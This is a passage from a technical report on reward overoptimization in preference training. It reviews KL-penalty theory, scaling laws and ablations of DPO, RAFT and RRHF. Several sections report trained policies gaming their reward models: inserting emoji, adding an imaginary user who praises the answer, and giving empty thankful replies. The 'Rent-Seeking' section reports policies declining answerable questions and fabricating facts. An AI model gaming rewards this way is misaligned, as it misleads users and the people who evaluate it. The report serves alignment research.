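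Huang and colleagues tested χPO in 2024 on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

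The difference is within the noise at the usual setting of one pass and a beta of 0.05. χPO's advantage appears when training runs long or beta is very small. Part of that advantage comes from χPO's stronger penalty at the same beta. χPO also ended much closer to the reference in KL.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Whether a KL penalty is enough also depends on how often the proxy reward contains extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

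The construction raises the combined probability of all responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average proxy reward, while the KL is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}.$$

Suppose a score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that probability to $c/t$, with $c=10$. At $t=1{,}000$, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the average score rises at least as much, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 10 nats in both cases.

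If true quality is light-tailed, its improvement vanishes as the KL does, so the proxy gain is almost entirely error. An SFT term would barely penalize the change. At $t=1{,}000$ the policy takes 1% of the probability from all other responses, which raises the SFT loss on ordinary chosen responses by 0.01.

The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about 50,000. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again implies that the average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$ times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits this kind of exploitation even when the error has heavy tails, provided its variance is finite.

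The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely rise together in practice. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem, but clipping the reward to bound it can distort it if real outcomes have extreme values.

### Light tails and real reward models

With light tails, a limit on KL limits the proxy gain, which goes to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's expected true quality without limit.

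Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results unless they are also independent of true quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average, but has normal errors with a variance of 4 for the rest. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level, yet average true quality returns to zero among responses with extremely high proxy scores, because almost all of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear light-tailed.

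Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the reward distribution for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and a sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about rarer ones.

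*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, though for best-of-K selection rather than KL-penalized training. It proves that when true quality is bounded and errors are independent of it, the quality of the selected response keeps improving as $K$ grows if errors are normally distributed, plateaus if they follow a Laplace distribution, and eventually falls back to that of a random response if their tails are heavier. If errors vary most for bad responses, selection can do worse than chance even when errors are normally distributed.

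They then examined 65 pairings of 13 learned reward models with five tasks, using 32 responses per prompt. In six pairings, all involving code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. On that task, selecting the best of 32 responses with Starling-7B lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing one at random. The spread of a model's highest scores poorly predicted which pairings would fail, so the roughly normal scores that Kwa and colleagues found are weak evidence of safety. With only 32 responses per prompt, the experiment cannot rule out failures at larger $K$ in the other 59 pairings.

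## Scaling experiments: how quality changes with distance from the reference

Scaling experiments measure how far a policy can move from the reference in practice before its quality falls. The theorems about heavy tails and missing coverage don't establish this distance, because they concern policies that could exploit a proxy reward. In the experiments, researchers optimize a policy with increasing strength, record its KL divergence from the reference policy at each stage, and plot quality against that divergence, using a better measure than the proxy reward.

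### Gold and proxy rewards

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments of this kind, using GPT-3 models. Human judgments would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It scored both responses in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

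The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model. Gao and colleagues optimized it against a proxy with either best-of-K selection or PPO, and they set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of PPO runs. With both methods, the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### Two laws and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the reverse KL between the optimized policy and the initial one. The square root is a natural scale because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas describe the gold score:

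$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

This report writes the paper's coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as $a$ and $b$ because $\beta$ already stands for the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score is zero for the initial policy, and one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficients depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-K law is better supported than the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to $K = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $K = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They chose the RL law because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The RL law cannot be right very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

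Each law has a single peak. For best-of-K, the slope $a - 2bd$ reaches zero at $d = a/(2b)$. With illustrative values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.12$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL of 6.25 nats and takes about 1,400 samples. The gold score there is $2.5 \times (0.6 - 0.3)$, or 0.75. For RL, the slope $a - b\ln d - b$ reaches zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.18$, that gives $d = 4.48$, a KL of about 20 nats and a gold score of 0.81.

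| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-K | Gold score, best-of-K | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 50 | About $10^{22}$ | −1.76 | 0.69 |

Both curves are flat near the peak. At half the peak's KL, a policy has 91% of the maximum gain under the best-of-K law and 95% under the RL law. At twice the peak's KL, it has 83% and 92%. These percentages do not depend on $a$ or $b$. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping short of it than by overshooting it by the same factor.

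Gao and colleagues offer an interpretation of the two coefficients. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for real quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real. This kind of error reduces $a$ but cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of $b$, to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better might still reward length after it has stopped helping. They did not test this explanation separately.

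Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their curves turned down later. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Above that, more data always helped, but extra passes over the same data did not. The coefficients followed no clean law in the amount of data, so the relation between data and safe distance remained unresolved.

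### The same KL under different methods

The illustrative RL curve peaks at about three times the KL of the best-of-K curve. This reflects Gao and colleagues' finding that RL needed far more KL than best-of-K, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Best-of-K chooses among responses from the initial policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Each RL step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

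When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, RL and best-of-K looked much more alike. RL began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A KL budget of 6 nats taken from a best-of-K curve would stop RL too early, and neither method's curve gives the right budget for DPO or RAFT.

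### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in one group of runs, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on it. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score.

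If a penalty only determines where on the curve training ends, a well-chosen stopping point can replace it. Methods without a penalty can then rely on short training instead, but someone has to choose when to stop, whereas a strong enough penalty makes the policy settle by itself.

The evidence is narrow because Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with only one pair of model sizes, and they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without a KL penalty still used PPO's clipping, which keeps each update near the previous policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

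The RL law also gives a prediction for training in rounds. Suppose that developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model after each of $k$ rounds, that each round covers a distance of $d/k$, and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. The final gold score is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k.$$

In the example, four rounds would raise the score at 20 nats from 0.81 to 1.93. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the law must stop holding once the rounds become very short. The gain comes from the new labels. RAFT draws new samples in every round but keeps the same reward model, so the formula gives no reason to expect a similar gain from it.

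### How much KL the preference data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, B\}}$. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $B$ is the KL budget (the paper's $K$, renamed because $K$ counts samples in this report).

Their theory treats optimization as a simple selection problem. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses suitable, so $p$ reflects how much the comparisons for some prompts reveal about others. The comparisons are the policy's only source of information about the rewards. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

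$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{B,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

One part of the minimum comes from the limit on KL. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by $m$ gives a KL of $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, so a limit of $B$ nats allows a shift of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2B}$. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where gold reward rises with the square root of KL. The other part comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. A policy can do no better than choose the best of these, and the highest of $2pM$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above the mean.

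Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair once, which reveals their full ranking. About $p\sqrt{2M}$ of the responses suit a given prompt, so the logarithm in the achieved gain is $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$. The gain grows the same way if the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The recommended KL budget grows like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. The table shows the budgets at which the data become the limiting factor, with $p$ set to 0.1 for illustration.

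| Comparisons | Budget from the upper limit (nats) | Budget from the construction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 300,000 | 11.0 | 4.4 |

Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the budget by only 1.2 to 2.3 nats. The upper limit on the gain rises by about 12% between the last two rows. The theory is much less useful for choosing the initial budget, because the two columns differ by a factor of at least 2.5 and a developer does not know $p$. The recommendation is therefore best read as a rule for adjusting a working budget when the amount of data changes.

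The theorem also doesn't account for the decline in gold reward, because it assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy beyond the budget does not change gold reward. Gold reward falls in real experiments because trained reward models are worse than this ideal.

### Testing the law with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained proxies from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot comparison site. Pairing these responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-K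 reached at any $K$.

With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The result also held under exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and so approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model changed a third of them and lowered the fit for the smallest proxy to about 95%.

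These results establish that the gain grows very slowly with the amount of data, but it is less certain that it grows as the square root of $\ln M$. A curve in $\ln M$ without the root explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, and fit slightly better than the square-root law with noisy ones. The two forms are hard to tell apart because $\ln M$ only doubles over this range of $M$, from 6.4 to 12.6, so its square root is nearly linear in $\ln M$. Paired tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

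The design has other limits. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so the measured effect of more comparisons includes the effect of more varied prompts. They fitted the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the fits support the rule for setting a budget only indirectly. They could test selection only up to best-of-8,192, which corresponds to a KL of 8 nats. They also trained no policies, and they leave that and tests on human preferences to future work.

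### The same rise and fall in DPO, IPO and SLiC

Direct preference methods have no separate proxy reward model to compare with a gold model, so in 2024 Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure quality. They asked it whether a model's summary of a Reddit post was better than the human-written one in the dataset. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, all small by current standards, on 92,000 pairs of summaries. Each model went through SFT, then one pass of DPO, IPO or the hinge version of SLiC. They repeated this for seven values of beta to produce policies at different distances from the reference.

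For all three losses, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined as beta fell and the KL grew. The same pattern appeared within single runs with small betas, where the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after a quarter of the pass and then got worse as their KL continued to grow. At 128 pairs per step, a quarter of the pass is about 180 steps, only 30 more than the learning-rate warmup.

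Rafailov and colleagues constrained training implicitly by using a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, fixed pairs and a single pass over the data. The policies still moved past the peak in quality, so even one pass can be too long.

At the same beta, IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO and SLiC and was less prone to overoptimization. This is consistent with the argument that a fixed target enforces the constraint better than DPO's unbounded target. The test is stricter than it appears because the target gap in this version of IPO is $1/\beta$, twice the original.

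Model size mattered more here than it had in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference at the same beta, performed worst, and its quality began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed closer, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. In a direct preference method the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy may help as a larger proxy reward model did in the 2022 experiments. In a smaller set of DPO and SLiC runs on Gemma2-2b with dialogue data, quality also rose and then fell with distance from the reference.

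Rafailov and colleagues found that the RL law, with win rate in place of gold score, fits these results surprisingly well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-K law, fit about as well as the RL law. The experiments therefore confirm that win rate rises and then falls as the square root of KL grows, but they do not single out one formula.

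Plotting win rates against forward KL, estimated from the drop in the average log probability of the chosen responses, gave another hump. Win rates rose with some drop in the likelihood of chosen responses and fell with a larger drop.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping works only if a developer can tell when quality has peaked. Rafailov and colleagues found that loss on held-out data, a good guide in ordinary supervised learning, is a poor one for these methods. They compared each checkpoint's win rate with its loss and with how often its implicit reward ranked the chosen response first. They found little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

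The null-space result suggests that this happens because the loss covers only the compared responses, while the win rate depends on what the policy currently writes. To find the peak, a developer has to sample from the policy during training and judge the samples, which removes some of the simplicity that makes offline methods attractive.

A tight KL budget does not ensure that the policy changes in useful ways either. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length explained variation in the implicit reward on text sampled from the trained model. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for smaller KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. Adding a length penalty changed the curve for the 2.8-billion-parameter model but did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made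 it worse.

In a toy experiment with a decision tree, probability moved to paths outside the data at all three betas tested, from 0.01 to 0.5. The amounts differed between DPO runs with the same settings, so neither the loss nor beta determined where the probability went.

### Where best-of-K turns down

Selection experiments from 2026 follow the same question with current reward models, and use tasks where a program can check the answer. Gui and colleagues show that the best-of-K curve depends on a single function. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at quantile $u$ of the proxy score, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. One more sample changes the expected quality by

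$$V_{K+1} - V_K = \int_0^1 u^K(1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

The factor $u^K(1-u)$ is the probability that the first $K$ samples all lie below $u$ and the next one lies above it. Since this factor is positive, more samples can reduce quality only if $Q$ falls somewhere. For large $K$, only a fall near the top matters, because new samples replace the current best only at about quantile $1 - 1/K$.

Suppose that responses are correct 40% of the time in the lower half of proxy scores and 80% of the time above that, except in the top 1%, where the proxy rewards a flaw and only 20% are correct. A random response is correct 59% of the time. Best-of-6 raises this to a peak of 76%, but best-of-32 gives 63% and best-of-100 only 42%. Because the flaw affects one response in a hundred, it would barely change the proxy's score on a benchmark of typical pairs.

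With real reward models, accuracy can rise and then fall as $K$ increases, or fall from the start. On a code-generation benchmark, accuracy under Eurus-RM-7B peaked at $K = 2$, where KL is at most 0.19 nats, and was 5.9 percentage points lower by $K = 32$, where KL is at most 2.5 nats. With InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, every increase in $K$ reduced accuracy, by 17.1 and 7.6 points in total. The best KL budget for both was therefore zero, even though Nemotron-340B is a very large reward model.

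The input format can also affect where accuracy peaks. Gui and colleagues had the reward model Tulu-3 8B score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both the problem and the answer, accuracy peaked at $K = 64$ and did not fall reliably after that. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at $K = 4$ and was 6.0 points lower by $K = 256$. Replacing the problem with a placeholder did not reproduce the fall, so missing information was not the whole cause.

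They also tested a form of early stopping for selection, using half of the labeled prompts to detect a bad top end and choose a limit on $K$, and the other half to measure the result. In the six pairings of reward model and task that had a bad top end, the limit improved accuracy by 9.2 points over always using best-of-32. Across all 65 pairings, the gain was 0.85 points.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly where the turn comes. Assume that the proxy scores of correct answers and those of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with means that differ by $g$ and standard deviations that differ by $s$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

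$$K^{*} = e^{g^2/(2s^2)}.$$

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, $K^*$ is about 23. When the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. A small change in how the proxy scores wrong answers can therefore raise the safe budget from about 2 nats to about 7.

These cases suggest that no single distance from the reference policy is safe. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant still ranks responses perfectly, so no amount of selection against it can do harm. A small move can be harmful if it goes toward an error close to the reference policy. Consistent with this, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that, under best-of-K, their standard reward model diverged from the gold reward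 as KL grew, while one that builds its score from a few non-negative factors stayed in line with it.

### Plateaus under a KL penalty

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (beta = 0.005). They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B policies for 600 steps against proxy reward models built from the same two models. The gold reward, an average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, rose and then leveled off, never falling more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The proxy reward kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of its gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

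In one run, the unsupported share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward stopped improving at step 370, but the proxy reward improved steadily throughout.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy from drifting far enough to do harm. Gao and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as a form of early stopping. The direct evidence is limited, however. In an exploratory run with a beta of 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 with betas of 0.01 and 0.05. The larger drop is within the range of the main runs, and the two stronger penalties had only one run each per setting.

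### Gold rewards as proxies

All of these curves depend on the measure used in place of true quality. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-K answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $K = 10$ the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At $K = 100$ it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At $K = 30{,}000$ it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model therefore also makes mistakes, and the smooth curves are averages over many such prompts.

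Newer gold models are better but still imperfect. The two in Wang and colleagues' experiment scored the same response higher in 91% of pairs, and language models acting as judges agreed with their average in 85% to 87%. If a gold model shares a weakness with the proxy, a policy that exploits that weakness will raise both scores, and the measured peak in quality will come later than the real one. Rafailov and colleagues' win rates have the same problem to the extent that GPT-4 favors some style that the policy learned.

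Human ratings would help, but they are available mainly for small moves away from the reference. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated ratings to predict how much people would gain from a policy close to the reference. Even best-of-2 was typically outside the range where its predictions had been checked. Only 4 of 2,101 best-of-$K$ results, with $K$ from 2 to 64, fell within that range.

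An average over one set of prompts can also miss large changes on others. Wang and colleagues measured gold reward on general instructions and also asked the trained policies simple factual questions. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama policy answered 35% of these questions correctly and left 21% unanswered. After training against the Llama proxy, which rewarded appearing diligent, it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy, which rewarded confident detail, invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The instructions used to measure gold reward included few questions without an answer, so the gold curve could reveal little of this fabrication.

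## Ablations of the KL penalty and of the sample source in ranking methods

The evidence on RAFT and RRHF comes from ablations smaller than the scaling experiments, which did not train any policy with either method. In these ablations, researchers added or removed a KL penalty or changed how often the policy supplied new samples. The main ones date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of about 7 billion parameters. In several, researchers measured success with the same reward model they used for training, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model would have appeared to improve.

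### RAFT with and without a penalty

Dong and colleagues ran their test on LLaMA-7B after supervised training on the chosen responses in a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. In each round, they sampled eight responses to each of 2,048 prompts, scored them with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and trained for two passes on the winning responses. The optional penalty on a candidate's log ratio affects only which response wins.

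| Run | KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity | Rise in loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 0.772 | 3.781 | – |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 0.036 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 | 0.044 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 | 0.044 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 | 0.044 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 0.167 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 0.095 |

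Perplexity here is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out chosen responses, so the last column can be calculated from the one before it. The SFT model was trained on responses of this kind, so the rise in loss roughly estimates the forward KL per token.

Without a penalty, RAFT raised the reward by 1.37. The strongest penalty reduced that gain by 8% and had little effect on perplexity or vocabulary diversity. Larger penalty coefficients kept the KL from the initial model lower over the rounds. Dong and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly trades reward for closeness to the initial model. They leave it optional for developers who have a KL limit to meet, because it requires extra computation with both the current and the initial model.

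Such a small effect is to be expected from the selection step. The best of eight initial samples had an average reward of 2.48, which implies that rewards for the same prompt had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2. To offset one point of reward, the log ratios of two candidates must differ by 10 nats with a coefficient of 0.1 and by 200 nats with 0.005, so the weaker penalty should almost never change which candidate is selected. Yet the reward fell by 0.056 between coefficients of 0 and 0.005, and by only 0.009 between 0.01 and 0.1. Some of the differences in the table are therefore probably variation between runs.

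PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 reached about the same reward as RAFT without a penalty, but its loss on the chosen responses rose more than four times as much. By this measure, RAFT's implicit restraints kept the policy closer to its starting point than PPO's explicit penalty. The comparison is imperfect because PPO trained only small added matrices (LoRA) while RAFT trained all the weights, and because PPO's coefficient adapted during training, so the table lists only its starting values.

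The runs with different penalties also lasted for different numbers of rounds, since each ended at its best model. No outside judge compared these runs. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 and seven people compare RAFT with PPO on 100 prompts, and both preferred RAFT, but the RAFT model in that comparison had no penalty. The ablation therefore shows that RAFT can stay fluent without a penalty, but not whether a penalty would improve or worsen its responses.

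### Overoptimization in RAFT

In a separate test, Dong and colleagues did use a gold reward model, the 3-billion-parameter reward model from their main experiments. They trained RAFT, with 16 samples per prompt, against two weaker reward models based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion).

With both proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT's gold reward peaked much higher than PPO's but then fell considerably as training continued. The decline was smaller with the GPT-Neo proxy, which agreed better with the gold model. Selecting from the policy's own samples therefore does not prevent overoptimization when the selection is repeated.

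RAFT training usually continues until the reward converges, but the gold reward typically fell when the proxy reward had leveled off or slowed down. Waiting several rounds to confirm that the proxy has leveled off would take the policy past its peak gold reward, and Dong and colleagues recommend stopping earlier. They did not repeat this test with a KL penalty, so it remains open whether the penalty would raise the gold peak or only delay the decline.

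Dong and colleagues had also met the problem by accident. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that contained emoji or the # sign, and the policy soon began to insert them at random positions. The team noticed because the variety of the selected responses dropped quickly, and they solved the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected samples. A developer can inspect the training set this way between rounds, but the safeguard depends on someone recognizing the flaw.

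### RRHF with fixed and fresh samples

RAFT always draws new samples, so its ablation cannot show the effect of using fixed samples. Yuan and colleagues tested that effect in 2023 with RRHF, which they argued needs no KL penalty. They compared its usual fixed samples with samples drawn during training.

The experiment started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had six responses, four from the model and two from the dataset. In the standard version, the four model responses stayed fixed for three passes over the data. In the iterated version, the trained model generated new ones after every three passes. In the online version, the current policy generated new ones every 32 steps. Perplexity here measures how predictable the generated text is to GPT-2, so it is not comparable with the perplexity in the RAFT table.

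| Source of the model's samples | KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before training | – | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| Fixed | 0 | −1.03 | 14.75 |
| Redrawn once, after three passes | 0 | −0.96 | 14.31 |
| Redrawn twice, after three and six passes | 0 | −0.94 | 14.51 |
| Redrawn every 32 steps | 0 | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| Redrawn every 32 steps | 0.01 | −0.86 | 19.76 |

The online policy had by far the highest reward but was useless, producing friendly, empty replies with repeated thanks and offers of further help. Adding the log-ratio penalty to the ranking score with a coefficient of 0.01 brought the reward and the perplexity back to ordinary levels.

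All these runs used the same starting model, loss and reward model. Without an explicit KL penalty, training on fixed samples produced a usable policy, while training on frequently refreshed samples produced a collapsed one. The fixed samples had therefore kept the policy close to the reference, as a KL penalty does in the online version. Longer training alone does not explain the collapse, because the policy whose samples were redrawn twice trained for nine passes and stayed fluent.

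Fixed samples limit what the policy can learn from the reward model, because the model never scores anything else the policy might write. Yuan and colleagues found that the trained policy's average reward ended close to the average reward of the best response in each set. In one run starting from Alpaca, the policy averaged −1.02 and the best responses averaged −0.95. When they trained only on the two dataset responses, the averages were −1.31 and −1.28, respectively. The online policy ended more than a point above the best-response average of any fixed set, because each refresh gave it new responses to exploit the reward model with.

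*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that, like best-of-K, several other forms of rejection sampling from a fixed model solve a KL-regularized objective with a transformed reward. Each update to the sampling model therefore also changes the reference policy in the KL term.

RAFT also refreshes its samples, but it did not collapse in its main experiments. The number of refreshes may explain the difference. Online RRHF refreshes its samples every 32 steps, which at 64 prompts per step is 2,048 prompts, the same as a RAFT round. But RAFT with eight samples leveled off after 15 to 18 rounds, while an online RRHF run of three passes would refresh its samples about 110 times. The reward models and losses also differed, so this comparison only suggests a cause.

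A coefficient of 0.01 rescued RRHF but had almost no effect in RAFT. A penalty in the ranking score grows as the policy drifts from the initial model. Suppose training has made a stock reply 50 nats more likely than it was under the initial model, and a human-written response 50 nats less likely. A coefficient of 0.01 then narrows the gap between their scores by one point. The collapsed policy's average reward was about 1.6 points above that of the dataset's chosen responses, so a one-point correction would often matter. For a policy that has drifted only a few nats, the correction is a few hundredths of a point.

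Yuan and colleagues did not measure KL, and perplexity is a poor substitute. When they trained plain LLaMA on fixed samples, its perplexity was 67.12, higher than that of the collapsed policy. They identified the collapse by reading the responses. Some policies also learned to add an imaginary user who praised the answer. Yuan and colleagues cut the responses at that point before scoring, so the table understates how much the policies learned to exploit the reward model.

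Human annotators compared only two of these policies, the one whose samples were redrawn once and the one with fixed samples. In 100 comparisons, they preferred the redrawn-sample policy ten times and called the other 90 ties, so occasional resampling can help. Nobody rated the online policy with the penalty, and its higher reward of −0.86 comes from the same reward model that the unpenalized policy had exploited.

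### RAFT and RLOO under a strong penalty

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested larger coefficients and found a weakness in how RAFT uses the penalty. They compared RAFT with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a reinforcement-learning method that also samples several responses per prompt but learns from all of them. With two samples, its update follows

$$\frac{R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)}{2}\;\nabla\big[\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big],$$

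where $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. RLOO raises the better response and lowers the worse one, in proportion to the difference in their scores. RAFT raises the better response by a full supervised step, whatever the difference, and ignores the other.

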